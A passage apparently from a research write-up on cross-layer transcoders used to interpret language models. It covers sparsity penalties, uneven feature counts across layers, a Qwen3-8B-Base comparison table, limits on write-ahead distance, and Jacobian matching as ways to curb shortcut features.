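The joined length may not be the main cause. The JumpReLU CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK* had a penalty that counted active features and ignored their decoder vectors, yet its features were still spread very unevenly. Any penalty that counts active features rewards a CLT for replacing several of them with one. Many CLTs still use the original penalty, including the one for image models in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026).

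Another proposal is to penalize large differences in the number of active features per layer. Lange and colleagues warn that this could force a CLT to invent features for layers that do very little. Zhuo and colleagues tested a strict version of equal numbers for a different reason, by comparing their method with a CLT that always has ten active features in each layer:

| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
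|---|---|---|---|
| Ten active features in every layer | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 active features, distributed freely | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Equal numbers of active features per layer therefore worsen reconstruction slightly and the replacement score somewhat more. But the experiment didn't test whether the additional features in late layers corresponded to steps the model takes. Even when a CLT has ten active features in a layer, features from earlier layers can still bypass that layer.

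Limiting how many layers ahead each feature can write would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. The limit would have to be very strict to prevent every shortcut, since the shortcut in the toy model crosses only one layer. Lange and colleagues present the limit as a way to avoid the worst cases.

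They also suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of the original neurons. Jacobian matching, which Olah tried on a per-layer transcoder, might also discourage the shortcut in the toy model, because the CLT's Jacobian differs from the original's. On a true input, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount in the original but has no effect on i in the CLT.
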